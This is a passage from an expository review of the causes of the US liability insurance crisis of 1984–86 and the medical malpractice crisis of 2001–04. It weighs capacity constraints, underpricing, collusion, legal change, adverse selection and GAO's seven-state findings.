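Insurers could end the shortage at once by raising money from investors, so the model needs a reason why they might not. One reason is that managers know more about their reserves than investors do, and investors who have just seen one bad surprise may expect another. Cummins and Danzon add that new money makes an insurer more likely to pay its old claims in full, but the holders of old policies pay nothing for that improvement. Some of the new investors' money therefore benefits those policyholders instead of the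 investors.

Insurers then have to rebuild surplus mainly from the profits that high prices bring. Once they have more surplus than they need, they hesitate to pay it out to shareholders, because they might later have to raise it again at a high cost. They use it to sell more cover instead, and prices fall. This soft market lasts until another large loss makes surplus scarce. The model explains the underwriting cycle as these swings in surplus and prices.

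Reinsurance lets an insurer sell more cover, and it became scarce towards the end of 1984, when European reinsurers cut back what they offered to American insurers. According to Abraham, the likely reasons were the strength of the dollar against European currencies and growing worry about American liability law. An insurer that had been selling $10 million policies and reinsuring everything above $1 million now had to carry more of the risk itself or sell smaller policies. Abraham thinks the cutback is a much more likely trigger for the hard market than falling interest rates, but he doubts that the two together explain its severity.

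The withdrawal of reinsurers fits the prices in GAO's survey, which rose much more for excess cover than for primary cover. Reinsurers typically bear the upper part of large losses, so their departure should affect excess policies most. But a growing number of very large awards would have the same effect. If an award rises from $2 million to $3 million, an insurer whose policy stops at $1 million pays nothing extra, but the loss doubles for the company that covers everything above $1 million.

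Winter wrote in 1991 that a model built on uncertainty and unequal information could fully explain how the liability insurance market moved over time. If a shortage of surplus raises prices, insurers should pay out less in claims per dollar of premium when surplus is low. Winter found this relationship in the cycles before 1980 but the opposite in the 1980s. He suggested that his figures for surplus were misleading because they left out the capacity of reinsurers. This is plausible given what happened in 1984, though the review treats the question as open. Gron's results supported the model for short-tail lines but not for long-tail lines such as general liability, where the crisis was worst.

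Cummins and Danzon tested the idea on data from individual insurers for 1980–88 and found the opposite of what the model implies. Insurers with more surplus relative to their liabilities charged more per dollar of expected claims, and the losses of the mid-1980s seem to have pushed that price down. They explain this by comparing a liability policy to a loan to the insurer. The buyer pays now and depends on the insurer being solvent when a claim falls due, so a policy from a weakened insurer is worth less. Premiums could still rise steeply in these years because expected claims grew faster than the price per dollar of expected claims fell.

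Investors were also more willing to supply capital than the simple version of the model suggests. Insurers raised unprecedented amounts of new capital in 1985 and 1986. This is compatible with the model, because high prices should attract new money, but it means that a shortage of capital alone could not have kept prices high for long.

The model also does not easily explain why some people could not buy cover at all. When something is scarce, its price should rise until supply matches demand, so a nurse-midwife with enough money should have found a seller. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* (1997) accepts much of the model but says that it does not explain this rationing, the most prominent feature of the crises. The paper's own explanation starts from the difference between what insurers and buyers know about the risk, which affects the contracts they are willing to sign after a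 loss of surplus.

Several studies have reported a regular, wave-like pattern in insurers' results, in which profits depend on those of the previous two years. Large unexpected losses cannot easily explain this pattern, because insurers would expect losses that came on schedule. But the pattern may be less regular than it looks, because estimates of the cycle's length are very uncertain, according to the review.

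### Insurers that charged too little

Many people in the industry thought liability insurance had been underpriced for years before the crisis, whereas in the previous explanations prices were roughly right until a shock hit the market. *Time* described a six-year rate war in which most insurers slashed their premiums. The price of commercial liability cover stayed about the same between 1979 and 1983, despite high inflation.

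Underpricing would make the later jump in premiums much bigger. The insurer in the example needed $45 to cover claims due in seven years. If competition had forced it to charge a quarter less, $34, a return to full cost at $81 would multiply the premium by 2.4. Lower interest rates and higher claim forecasts would account for part of that increase, and the end of the discount for the rest.

By 1989 insurers had revised their estimates so far that the premiums for 1983 and 1984 no longer covered claims and operating expenses, even after allowing for investment income. This shortfall alone does not show that the premiums were unreasonable when set, because an insurer can set a sensible price and then have bad luck. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, tried to find out whether some insurers had charged too little given what they could have known when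 they sold the policies.

They considered two reasons why an insurer might underprice its policies. The first is moral hazard on the insurer's side. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, and if the company fails, state guaranty funds pay many of its claims with money collected from other insurers. These levies did not depend on how much risk an insurer took, and many customers neither knew nor cared whether their insurer was sound. In a long-tail line, a company with little reputation to protect could therefore sell cheap policies, grow for years before most of the claims fell due, and leave others to pay them if it failed.

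The second reason is poor information. When insurers forecast the same risk differently, the one with the lowest forecast tends to offer the lowest price and win the customer. Experienced insurers learn to correct for this "winner's curse" by raising their forecasts. Newcomers may not, and they then tend to win the customers that everyone else expects to cost more.

In both cases, a few companies can push down prices across the market. A careful insurer that has spent money finding and assessing its customers expects to earn that money back when they renew. It may therefore match a competitor's low price for a year or two rather than lose them for good, as long as the premium covers the immediate cost.

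Harrington and Danzon had no data on what different insurers charged for identical policies, so they looked for signs of low prices in the accounts of more than 200 insurers in each year from 1980 to 1982. They measured how much each insurer had revised its forecast of a year's losses five years later, and how fast its premiums, net of reinsurance, had grown. An insurer that had charged too little should show both a large revision and unusually fast growth. One that had merely been unlucky would show only the large revision, and one with a popular new service might show only the fast growth.

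The forecasts proved badly wrong in all three years, and the errors grew.

| Revision of the loss forecast after five years | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average insurer (mean) | 18.6% | 29.3% | 39.0% |
| Median insurer | 7.4% | 11.3% | 19.9% |
| 90th percentile | 74.2% | 110.6% | 119.6% |
| 10th percentile | −30.1% | −27.0% | −26.1% |

Harrington and Danzon then asked which kinds of insurer had both large revisions and fast growth. They used heavy reliance on reinsurance as their main sign that an insurer had weak incentives to stay solvent. Regulators looked at an insurer's liabilities after reinsurance, so a company could hide rapid growth by passing claims on to a reinsurer, sometimes a financially weak one. Harrington and Danzon also expected mutuals to be more cautious than companies with shareholders. They used recent entry into the market and a small share of business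 in general liability as signs that an insurer had poor information.

The signs of weak incentives fitted the pattern. For every extra 10 per cent of its assets that an insurer was due from reinsurers, its later forecast revision was about 16 percentage points higher in 1980 and 27 points higher in 1982, and its premiums grew 6 to 10 points faster in each of the three years. In 1981 the link with revisions was too weak to rule out chance. Mutuals revised their forecasts by 14 to 37 points less than other insurers and grew more slowly, although the difference in growth was small in 1982. New entrants grew faster in some years but did not have larger revisions, which does not fit well with the idea that they charged too little out of ignorance.

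Riskier business might explain why companies that bought a lot of reinsurance made larger revisions, but it does not explain why their business also grew faster after subtracting what they had passed on to reinsurers. This combination of larger revisions and faster growth is the best evidence in the study, but it is indirect. The sample for the revisions includes only insurers that survived for five years, so it leaves out some of those most likely to have underpriced, though Harrington and Danzon ran further tests and thought this unlikely to matter much. Two other possible signs of recklessness, high debts and a large share of investments in company stock, had no clear connection with underpricing. In a direct test, insurers with larger revisions grew faster in every year, but without a few extreme cases the result was clear only in 1982.

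Harrington and Danzon also do not say how much of the crisis came from underpricing. They conclude that claims had risen unexpectedly across the industry. Even the median insurer had to raise its forecast for 1982 by a fifth, and many insurers had no obvious reason to gamble. Specialist reinsurers made revisions 43 to 60 points larger than those of other insurers with similar characteristics, without growing any faster, which looks like bad luck. These larger revisions also make the reinsurers' retreat in 1984 easier to understand.

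Some insurers' mistakes made them insolvent. About 10 property and liability insurers a year became insolvent between 1969 and 1983. From 1984 to 1990 the average was 32, and the guaranty funds' annual levies rose from $37 million to $492 million. Mission, which had stopped insuring the day-care centres, was among the insurers that failed. A congressional subcommittee thought the practices of Mission and Transit Casualty, another failed insurer, resembled those of the savings and loan associations then collapsing, and asked GAO to compare them.

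### Were insurers colluding?

Consumer advocates blamed the insurers. In 1985 Ralph Nader and Robert Hunter, the president of the National Insurance Consumer Organization, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether insurers were illegally boycotting some businesses. Hunter called the shortage "a manufactured crisis intended to bloat insurer profits and reduce victims' rights".

People had reason to be suspicious of insurers. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law. Insurers also shared information through the Insurance Services Office, which collected claims data from many companies and sent its members suggested rates. Critics pointed out that large premium increases in the past had led to years of high profits, and that insurers were using the crisis to campaign for limits on lawsuits.

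Twenty state attorneys general brought an antitrust suit against 32 insurance industry defendants in 1988 and settled it in 1994. According to Business Insurance's *Crisis boosts risk management practices, profile*, the settlement reduced the industry's influence over the Insurance Services Office and funded a new institute to help public bodies manage risk. The settlement did not establish that the defendants had broken the law, so the suit does not resolve what caused the crisis.

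Abraham thinks collusion is a poor explanation for the crisis. Many insurers competed in the industry, and they had been in a price war until shortly before the crisis. He doubts they could have formed a disciplined national cartel within a year or two. They also could not have charged customers extra to recover past losses, which some critics alleged they did, because new companies without such losses could have undercut them.

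The crisis led directly to the creation of the Bermuda insurers ACE and XL, which took much of the excess liability business that had gone to London. Cities formed pools to insure one another, and in 1986 Congress made it easier for businesses of all kinds to set up their own liability insurers. Much of this business never returned to commercial insurers, a loss that a cartel would have had good reason to fear. An actuary quoted by *Business Insurance* put the self-insured share of the commercial market at about half, compared with less than 20 per cent in the 1970s.

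Insurers' profits do not suggest a successful cartel either. The Tort Policy Working Group reported that their rate of return in 1986 was about equal to their ten-year average. In an appendix, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division judged collusion an unlikely cause and blamed changes in liability law. The group belonged to an administration that was campaigning for limits on lawsuits, so its conclusion about the law deserves some caution. But Cummins and Danzon, both academic economists, found that insurers charged only slightly more than usual for each dollar of expected claims, which also suggests that profits were not unusually high.

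Abraham accepts that some profiteering is possible in small markets. If a state has only 2,000 doctors and one insurer covers 90 per cent of them, that insurer might double its rates for some specialties without attracting a competitor for a while. State regulators would struggle to prove that the increase was unjustified, because nobody could predict the claims with much confidence.

Abraham's strongest objection to the cartel theory, taken from the legal scholar George Priest, is that a cartel makes money by selling at high prices, but in 1986 insurers were turning away bars and day-care centres that would have paid them. Interest rates, reinsurance and rising claims explain part of the crisis. Abraham attributes the rest to insurers' loss of confidence in their ability to predict what courts would make them pay.

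## The general liability crisis of 1984–86: changes in the law

Abraham reports that the losses American insurers covered under commercial liability policies grew by 130 per cent between 1979 and 1984, while gross national product grew by about 50 per cent. Abraham also reports that New York City, which insured itself, paid five times as much in settlements and judgments in 1985 as in 1978. This growth supports explanations that attribute the crisis to changes in the law, but those explanations account less well for its timing.

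Part of the growth had economic rather than legal causes. Damages replace lost earnings and pay medical bills, so they rise with incomes and health-care costs. Between 1975 and 1984, prices rose by 83 per cent, real income per head by 17 per cent and real health-care costs by 23 per cent. Abraham estimates that these changes alone would have roughly doubled the cost of liability insurance.

In its first report, in 1986, the Tort Policy Working Group put much of the blame for the crisis on the courts. According to *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Logue 1996), the group's evidence was that federal courts received more than eight times as many product liability suits in 1985 as in 1974, and that the average jury verdict in such cases rose from $394,580 to $1,850,452 in a decade.

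These figures probably overstate the change for an ordinary business. Most claims settle before trial, and a few very large awards can raise the average verdict. Asbestos suits surged the most, according to *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis*, though other product suits also increased. The National Center for State Courts found no evidence of a national "litigation explosion" between 1981 and 1984 in state trial courts, which hear most injury cases.

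Steady growth also does not obviously explain a sudden jump. George Priest, a legal scholar who blamed the law, pointed out that no trial or settlement statistics came close to matching premiums that rose fourfold, tenfold or fifteenfold in a few months. Million-dollar verdicts increased sharply in 1983, but Logue notes that they had increased faster in product cases in 1979 and in malpractice cases in 1981, and no crisis followed.

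The objection is weaker if something held premiums down while losses grew. Total premiums hardly moved in the early 1980s, when interest rates were high and insurers were cutting prices. Premiums would have had to reach 2.3 times their old level to catch up with a 130 per cent rise in losses, and they nearly tripled. Premiums catching up with losses could therefore explain much of the average increase, but not the tenfold increases or why some insurers stopped selling.

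Comparisons between places give mixed evidence on whether the law mattered. *The Performance of Liability Insurance in States with Different Products-Liability Statutes*, a study of insurers' own files, found that insurance results differed dramatically between states with different statutes and that the differences persisted. But Ontario had a similar crisis under quite different law. Canadian judges usually decided injury cases without a jury, losers paid most of the winner's legal costs, and damages for pain and suffering were capped at about $200,000. Nearly half the Canadian manufacturers in one survey saw their liability premiums double for 1986, and some bus operators reported increases of 1,000 to 2,000 per cent.

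In *The Social Insurance-Deterrence Dilemma of Modern North American Tort Law*, Trebilcock, who collected the Canadian evidence, still thinks the law was mainly responsible. He suggests that insurers expected Canadian courts to follow American ones. He also suggests that Canadian premiums started lower and rose less, although he calls his data on premiums fragmentary. Another possible explanation is that insurers in both countries depended on some of the same international reinsurers, which were cutting back.

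### Priest's unravelling pools

In *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*, Priest asked why wider liability had made insurers worse at bearing risk than the businesses they insured. He thought most accounts of the crisis overlooked this puzzle. Businesses held liable for more harm should want more insurance, and nothing had made insurance much more expensive to administer. Yet insurers were selling less of it. They cut coverage for Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million and raised the deductible for Baton Rouge, Louisiana, from $100,000 to $500,000.

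According to Priest, courts widened liability because they wanted injured people to be compensated and expected businesses to spread the cost through their prices. But most Americans already had health or disability cover, private or public, so Priest argues that the courts added little new insurance. In his view, they mainly moved existing protection from "first-party" policies, which cover the policyholder's own injuries, to liability policies bought by manufacturers and service providers.

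Priest considers liability insurance a poor substitute for first-party insurance, which people buy to cover their own losses. He estimates that liability awards provide 2.6 times as much cover as consumers would choose to buy, and that administrative costs are 2.75 to 5.75 times as high. Most importantly, he argues, liability insurers have more difficulty separating high risks from low ones. An insurer that covers a driver's own injuries can set the premium by age, mileage and past accidents, but a car manufacturer has to build the cost of its liability into the price of the car, so a careful driver pays as much as a reckless one.

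The next step is adverse selection. The more a pool's members differ in risk, the more the safest overpay and the more likely they are to leave. Consumers leave by not buying the product, and businesses leave by insuring themselves or forming a mutual or captive. Each departure raises the average expected loss, and so the premium, for those who remain.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of businesses in three classes, with expected losses of $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 a year. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges every business the pool's average expected loss, with nothing added for expenses. A business leaves when the premium exceeds 1.5 times its own expected loss, which is $15,000, $30,000 or $90,000 depending on its class.

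| Expected losses of the businesses in the pool | Premium | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 | $30,000 | The $10,000 class |
| $20,000 and $60,000 | $40,000 | The $20,000 class |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | Nobody |

The middle-risk class would stay at a premium of $30,000, which is the most it will pay. It leaves because the premium rises by another $10,000 when the safest class leaves.

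The pool unravels because the three classes' expected losses are far apart. High losses alone would not unravel it. If the classes expected to lose $10,000, $12,000 and $14,000, the premium would be $12,000 and everyone would stay. They would also stay if all three losses doubled, because the premium would double and so would the most each class was willing to pay.

An insurer can sometimes save such a pool by covering less. Suppose pollution accounts for $48,000 of the riskiest class's expected loss. If the insurer excludes pollution, the three classes' expected losses become $10,000, $20,000 and $12,000, and the premium drops to $14,000, which every class is willing to pay. Priest interprets the higher deductibles, lower limits and new exclusions of 1985–86 as attempts to save pools in this way. When these changes did not work, he argues, insurers refused to sell because they could not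 find any group of customers similar enough to share a pool.

He also cites the growth of captive and mutual insurers, and a survey of America's 500 largest companies in which 25 per cent had withdrawn products or services because of liability. Injury rates were stable or falling in nearly every field, so rising injuries do not explain why insurers retreated.

The evidence that businesses left the pools is consistent with Priest's argument, but it doesn't establish whether they left before or after insurers withdrew coverage. A city might form a mutual because it is safer than average and no longer wants to subsidise others, or because its insurer has just cancelled its policy. Many of the best-known cases, including the nurse-midwives and the day-care centres, began with an insurer's withdrawal.

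The argument also does not fully explain those withdrawals. In the example, the riskiest businesses can still buy cover for $60,000. To explain a complete refusal, Priest has to assume that even the last businesses left in the pool differ too much to be insured together. Adverse selection also requires buyers to know more about their risks than the insurer does, and not all of them do. A chemical company may know better than its insurer what it has buried, but a day-care centre has no obvious advantage in predicting which claims a court will accept. More generally, Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, calls adverse selection "an exaggerated threat".

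Other critics accept many of Priest's facts but dispute his interpretation. Steven Croley and Jon Hanson, whose work Logue summarises, argue that the same events are compatible with an efficient expansion of product liability. For example, a product's withdrawal may be an improvement if buyers will not pay a price that includes the cost of the injuries it causes. In *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, Hanson and Logue question whether first-party insurance sorts risks better than liability insurance. A health insurer does not normally charge people more for using a dangerous product, but they do pay more if the product's price includes a liability premium.

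Logue says that neither Priest nor his critics explain why the crisis came when it did, since liability had been expanding since the 1960s. He allows that unravelling would help explain why events moved so fast once they began, because each departure causes the next. The market then recovered quickly. Midwives and day-care centres were finding cover again by early 1987, although courts had not returned to the law of the 1950s. Priest denied that this was a true recovery. He argued that cities had not replaced the playground equipment and diving boards they had removed, and that many buyers had stopped complaining only because they now insured themselves.

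### Abraham's unpredictability premium

In his own explanation, Abraham divides the increase in premiums into three parts. One part comes from the underwriting cycle and another from the predictable growth of liability. The third, which he calls an "unpredictability" premium, is an additional charge for the risk that liability would grow in ways nobody had foreseen. This explanation does not require buyers to know more than insurers, because neither could predict how the law would change.

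Suppose an insurer expects a policy to cost it $10,000, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the courts will widen liability and raise the cost to $40,000. The expected cost is now $13,000. The insurer will charge more than that, because it must hold enough surplus to pay $40,000 and because the one-in-ten figure is a guess. Trebilcock describes the problem using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Buyers may also want more cover because they fear the same rulings. In *Great and Not So Great Expectations*, a later model of the crisis, changed expectations both reduce the supply of insurance and increase the demand for it.

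Several legal developments gave insurers reason to worry. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that asbestos manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known of it when they sold their products. An insurer had no way to estimate the cost of such a claim, however closely it studied a company's products and safety record.

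Joint and several liability made a policyholder's losses depend on other companies. Under this rule, an injured person can collect the whole judgment from any one of the responsible defendants. If four companies owe $1 million and three are bankrupt, the fourth pays everything, even if it caused only a tenth of the harm. An insurer pricing that company's policy has to guess who the other defendants will be and whether they will still have money many years later. For example, Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982.

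The federal Superfund law of 1980 applied a similar rule to the clean-up of hazardous waste sites. Liability was strict, meaning that nobody had to prove carelessness, and retroactive, covering waste dumped long before the law existed. Companies that had produced or transported the waste were liable, as were the site's owners and operators. A small manufacturer's bill could therefore depend on how much waste others had left at the same dump and how poisonous it was. Abraham feared that courts would extend the same standards to personal injury claims, which he thought would very likely make those claims uninsurable.

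Some courts also began to award damages to people who had been exposed to a danger but were not yet ill. After chemicals from a landfill in Jackson Township, New Jersey, contaminated nearby wells, a jury awarded the residents almost $16 million, about half of it for future medical checks. Many more people are exposed to a chemical than develop a disease from it, and those exposed are harder to identify in advance.

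Abraham acknowledges that some of these decisions were not settled law. The New Jersey court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances in 1984, before the worst of the crisis. He says underwriters had come to distrust courts so much that they often overlooked the difference between strict and generous states, or between a minor trial court's ruling and one that an appeal court had endorsed. If he is right, insurers charged some of the extra premium to cover rules that most courts never adopted.

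### Asbestos claims on old policies

Courts also had to decide which losses existing policies covered. Asbestos diseases typically appear 20 to 30 years after exposure, so a company might have bought policies from several insurers between a worker's first exposure and the diagnosis. The usual occurrence policy covered bodily injury that took place during the policy period, but it did not specify when the injury from a slowly developing disease took place.

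Suppose a worker breathes in asbestos from 1962 to 1968 and falls ill in 1979. If the injury occurs at exposure, the asbestos manufacturer's 1962–68 policies cover the claim, but if it occurs when the disease appears, only the 1979 policy does. In *Keene Corp. v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court held that exposure, the hidden development of the disease and its appearance all counted as injury. Every policy from 1962 to 1979 would therefore cover the worker's claim, and the manufacturer could choose one of them to pay it in full, up to that policy's limit.

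The ruling let a manufacturer with thousands of claims draw on the limits of many years of policies, including years whose insurers had thought they owed nothing more. It did not increase the damages owed to any worker. Other courts adopted different rules, so the cost of the same policy could depend on where the dispute was heard.

Priest observes that asbestos injuries had been accumulating steadily. The change was in who paid for them. Workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without a lawsuit, generally prevented them from suing their employers but let them sue the manufacturers of the asbestos. A federal appeals court first upheld such a claim in 1973. Better science helped claimants prove what had caused a disease, but it did not enable insurers to forecast how many people would get it. In *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution*, Abraham (2021) ranks the rise of claims over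 such slowly developing harm alongside the nineteenth century's adoption of liability for negligence.

Many of the claims reached Lloyd's of London, which had insured and reinsured American businesses for decades. Wealthy individuals called Names supplied its capital and had unlimited personal liability. A Lloyd's syndicate normally kept each year's accounts open for three years, then closed them by paying the members of a later year to take over any remaining claims. So Names who joined around 1980 could become liable for asbestos claims on policies sold in the 1950s.

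Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on the policy years 1988 to 1992. The major causes included asbestos and pollution claims, a series of disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, and some syndicates' practice of reinsuring one another's catastrophe losses. In 1996 Lloyd's transferred its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas. The losses show that Lloyd's fear of old American liability policies was realistic, but not that it charged too little for the policies it sold in 1985.

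### The pollution exclusion

In the early 1970s, insurers had tried to limit their exposure to pollution claims. Their standard policy excluded the release of pollutants unless it was "sudden and accidental". They said they had meant to cover a burst tank, for example, but not one that leaked for years.

When residents near the Jackson Township landfill sued, the township asked its insurer to pay. The insurer relied on the policy's pollution exclusion, which had an exception for "sudden and accidental" discharges. In 1982 a New Jersey court read that phrase to mean unexpected and unintended, so a slow leak could be covered if the township had neither expected nor intended the damage. Some other courts held that "sudden" meant abrupt.

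Superfund also raised questions that insurers had not considered when they wrote the old policies. The policies covered "damages" for harm to other people's property. Environmental Law Reporter (1983) asked whether this included the cost of obeying a government order to clean up, and whether an insurer had to pay for cleaning the policyholder's own land. Both questions came up in Michigan after a fire at a chemical plant owned by US Aviex, when water used to fight it carried chemicals into the ground. The Michigan Court of Appeals decided that Aviex's insurer had to pay for cleaning up the groundwater.

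An insurer that loses such a case can raise its price or change the policy's wording. In 1986 the industry's revised standard policy dropped the pollution exclusion's exception for sudden and accidental releases and expressly excluded the cost of government-ordered clean-ups. The new exclusion was nearly total, though it left some cover for products and completed work. Trebilcock reports that 47 companies had already closed hazardous waste facilities in 1985 because they could not get insurance, after two of the four major insurers in that market withdrew.

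Rewriting the policy left some uncertainty. Courts later disagreed about whether the new exclusion applied to everyday accidents such as carbon monoxide escaping from a faulty furnace, and in 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court limited it to traditional environmental pollution. The exclusion also had no effect on policies already sold. Congress tightened the standards for Superfund clean-ups in 1986, and a consulting firm had estimated that such standards would raise the average cost of cleaning up a site to at least 2.6 times its previous level.

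The old policies therefore led to disputes long after insurers had stopped selling them. Abraham (1993), in *Cleaning Up the Environmental Liability Insurance Mess*, described the litigation over Superfund cover as "massive" and wasteful. The actuarial paper *Estimation of Liabilities Due to Inactive Hazardous Waste Sites* (1994) reported growing pressure on insurers to set aside large sums for these sites. One estimate, as of the end of 1996, put American insurers' eventual environmental costs at $45 billion to $73 billion.

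### One ruling, thousands of policies

Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 occurrence policies a year for 20 years and expects to pay another $5,000 on each, so its loss reserve is $100 million. If the remaining cost of each policy varies independently with a standard deviation of $50,000, the standard deviation of the total is about $7 million, because lower-than-expected costs on some policies largely offset higher-than-expected costs on others.

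If a court now interprets a standard clause in a way that raises the expected cost of every policy by 30 per cent, the insurer owes another $30 million. Selling more policies does not help. With twice as many, the standard deviation from ordinary luck would increase only to about $10 million, but the ruling would cost $60 million.

Insurers have to pay these losses from surplus, as they do other losses on old policies. Uncertainty about legal doctrine is therefore a source of correlated losses, even among policyholders who work in different industries and cause separate accidents, if the same legal rule or policy clause applies to them.

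The length of the tail determines how many policies a ruling affects. If only the current year's 1,000 policies were still open, the same ruling would cost $1.5 million. This is one reason insurers wanted to replace occurrence policies with claims-made ones.

A state court's decision does not bind courts in other states, which limits the correlation. But insurers across the country used the same standard wording, so lawyers could take an argument that had succeeded in New Jersey and try it elsewhere. Courts can also overturn earlier rulings. PropertyCasualty360's *Black Hole Looms In Pollution Liability* (2005) describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2003 that clean-up costs were "damages" under general liability policies, overturning a 1994 ruling. Insurers that had set their reserves based on the 1994 ruling then had to reconsider policies sold decades earlier.

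Trebilcock agrees with Danzon that selling several kinds of liability cover does little to diversify the risk of changes in the law. Reinsurance spreads the losses, but they remain correlated because a reinsurer may hold a share of the same risk from dozens of insurers.

Legal change also fits well with the capacity-constraint model, which requires a large shock to surplus but does little to explain its source. *New rate hikes seen as major insurers boost their reserves* (Greenwald, 1986) reported that in January 1986 the insurer CIGNA announced a $1.2 billion charge against its earnings to increase its reserves. The charge equalled 28 per cent of the reserves it had held at the end of 1984. Rulings, inflation and underpricing may all have contributed to this shock.

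### Were the insurers right to be afraid?

Abraham admitted that he could not verify his explanation without "psychoanalyzing" the people who set the premiums. He had little evidence of why insurers' confidence had collapsed in 1985 in particular, apart from the retreat of reinsurers, which itself needed explaining. He wrote that only later claims on those years' policies would show whether insurers had been paranoid or realistic.

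Logue collected figures that allow a partial test. They show how much American property and liability insurers had, after five years, revised their original forecasts of each year's losses. A positive figure means the original forecast was too low.

| Year of the accidents | Revision after five years |
|---|---|
| 1982 | +4.4% |
| 1983 | +8.9% |
| 1984 | +10.6% |
| 1985 | +6.5% |
| 1986 | −3.2% |
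| 1987 | −5.3% |
| 1988 | −4.2% |

Insurers were still too optimistic in 1985, during the crisis, and slightly too pessimistic from 1986. The figures combine all kinds of property and liability insurance, but Logue finds a similar pattern in the individual lines. This evidence suggests that insurers had good reason to raise their forecasts but then raised them slightly too much.

Taxes may have distorted the forecasts. Logue argues that insurers had an incentive to exaggerate their reserves in 1984–86 because they expected Congress to change the tax law. An insurer that added an unnecessary $100 to its reserves in 1985 could deduct it from income taxed at 46 per cent, saving $46. If it released the $100 in 1989, it would pay only $34, at a rate of 34 per cent, and would have had the use of the money in between. Logue calls his evidence equivocal, and the excess reserves continued after the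 opportunity had passed. The forecasts made in 1984 and 1985 still turned out too low, which is even more striking if insurers were exaggerating them.

Insurers can forecast claims accurately and still add a large charge for uncertainty to the premium. But Cummins and Danzon found that insurers charged only slightly more than usual for each dollar of expected claims, which leaves little room for a large charge of this kind across the whole market. The charge may have been larger in particular lines. Insurers may also have responded to uncertainty mainly by selling less cover, and average premiums don't reflect refusals, such as a refusal to insure a waste dump.

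Insurers' results from 1986 onwards cannot show what would have happened if they had kept selling the old policies, because they had introduced the nearly total pollution exclusion, reduced their limits and moved some customers to claims-made cover. The huge asbestos and pollution losses of the following decade came mostly from policies sold before these changes.

In a later essay, *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis*, Abraham called the legal climate the main long-term cause of the 1984–86 crisis and said that quick reforms could not fix it. By 1987, 42 states had passed laws to restrict injury suits, but his *The Once and Future Crisis* still predicted a milder crisis in the mid-1990s because several of the underlying causes remained. In 1995, however, liability insurance was cheap, and some in the industry were asking whether the underwriting cycle had ended. Courts were still deciding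 who should pay for asbestos and Superfund sites, so unsettled law was evidently not enough to cause a crisis when insurers had plenty of surplus and had excluded the risks they feared most.

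## The medical malpractice crisis of 2001–04

In the mid-1990s malpractice insurance was as cheap and plentiful as other liability cover. The median state's premiums for internists, surgeons and obstetricians rose by no more than 2 per cent in 1996 and 1997, after inflation. In 2001–02 premiums in some states rose by as much as 60 per cent, and in 2003 the median state's premiums rose by 17 to 18 per cent, according to Harrington and colleagues.

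In December 2001 the St. Paul Companies announced that it would stop selling malpractice insurance because of large losses. St. Paul had led the switch to claims-made policies in the 1970s and had been the largest malpractice insurer for decades, though GAO ranks it second when it left. Three other large insurers, PHICO, MIIX and Reciprocal of America, also stopped selling malpractice cover. Doctors in some states went on strike or gave up high-risk procedures, but Harrington and colleagues note that researchers found limited evidence of widespread harm to patients' access to care.

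Most doctors already had claims-made policies, so the long tail of occurrence policies cannot explain this crisis, though it might explain the first. A national database of payments on behalf of doctors, a Texas file of closed claims, and insurers' annual statements, which show how each year's loss estimates later changed, also gave researchers better data than they had before.

### GAO's seven states

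For its 2003 report, GAO studied seven states: California, Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Texas. It chose them to include large and small states, states with and without damage caps, and states with and without steep premium increases. It also interviewed insurers, regulators, trial lawyers and medical associations, and examined the accounts of the country's 15 largest malpractice insurers. Because GAO picked the states for their differences, the sample cannot provide national averages, but it shows how much the crisis varied from state to state.

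In 2002 the largest insurer in Florida charged general surgeons $174,300 a year in Dade County and $89,000 elsewhere in the state. The largest insurer in Minnesota charged $10,140 for the same cover. Since 1999 the premium had risen by about 75 per cent in Dade County and about 2 per cent in Minnesota.

GAO found four causes of the increases. The first and largest was the rising cost of claims. The table shows how much it grew in four of the states between 1998 and 2001, after adjusting for inflation. Paid losses are the cash that insurers paid out in a year. Incurred losses are their estimates of what the year's new claims will cost, plus any corrections to estimates for earlier years.

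| State | Growth in paid losses | Growth in incurred losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 142.1% | 197.5% |
| Pennsylvania | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| California | 38.7% | 40.5% |
| Minnesota | 8.7% | 73.2% |

The second cause was lower investment income. The 15 largest insurers earned about 5.6 per cent on their investments in 2000 and an estimated 4.0 per cent in 2002. Their investments were about 4.5 times their annual premiums, so GAO calculated that the fall of 1.6 percentage points would raise premiums by about 7.2 per cent. These insurers held about 79 per cent of their investments in bonds, and almost no malpractice insurer lost money on its investments between 1997 and 2001, although critics often blamed stock market losses.

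The third cause was the end of price competition that had kept some insurers' premiums below the eventual cost of claims. The fourth was a rise in the price of reinsurance, partly because reinsurers had lost money on the terrorist attacks of September 2001. This rise probably had little effect on what doctors paid. One insurer told GAO that its reinsurance rates had risen by about 50 per cent, which added only 2 to 3 per cent to its premiums.

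Investment returns and reinsurance also cannot easily explain why premiums soared in Dade County and hardly moved in Minnesota, since insurers in both places bought similar bonds. Claims are a more likely explanation, but GAO could not find out why they had become more expensive. Insurers had not reported the number of claims by state before 2000, and they did not report how many doctors they covered. They also did not separate settlements from trial verdicts, or payments for medical costs and lost earnings from payments for pain and suffering. GAO therefore could not tell whether patients were suing more often or winning more money. People in the industry offered many explanations, including a "lottery mentality" among patients and worse care under managed-care companies, but GAO could not test them.

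### Cheap cover in the 1990s

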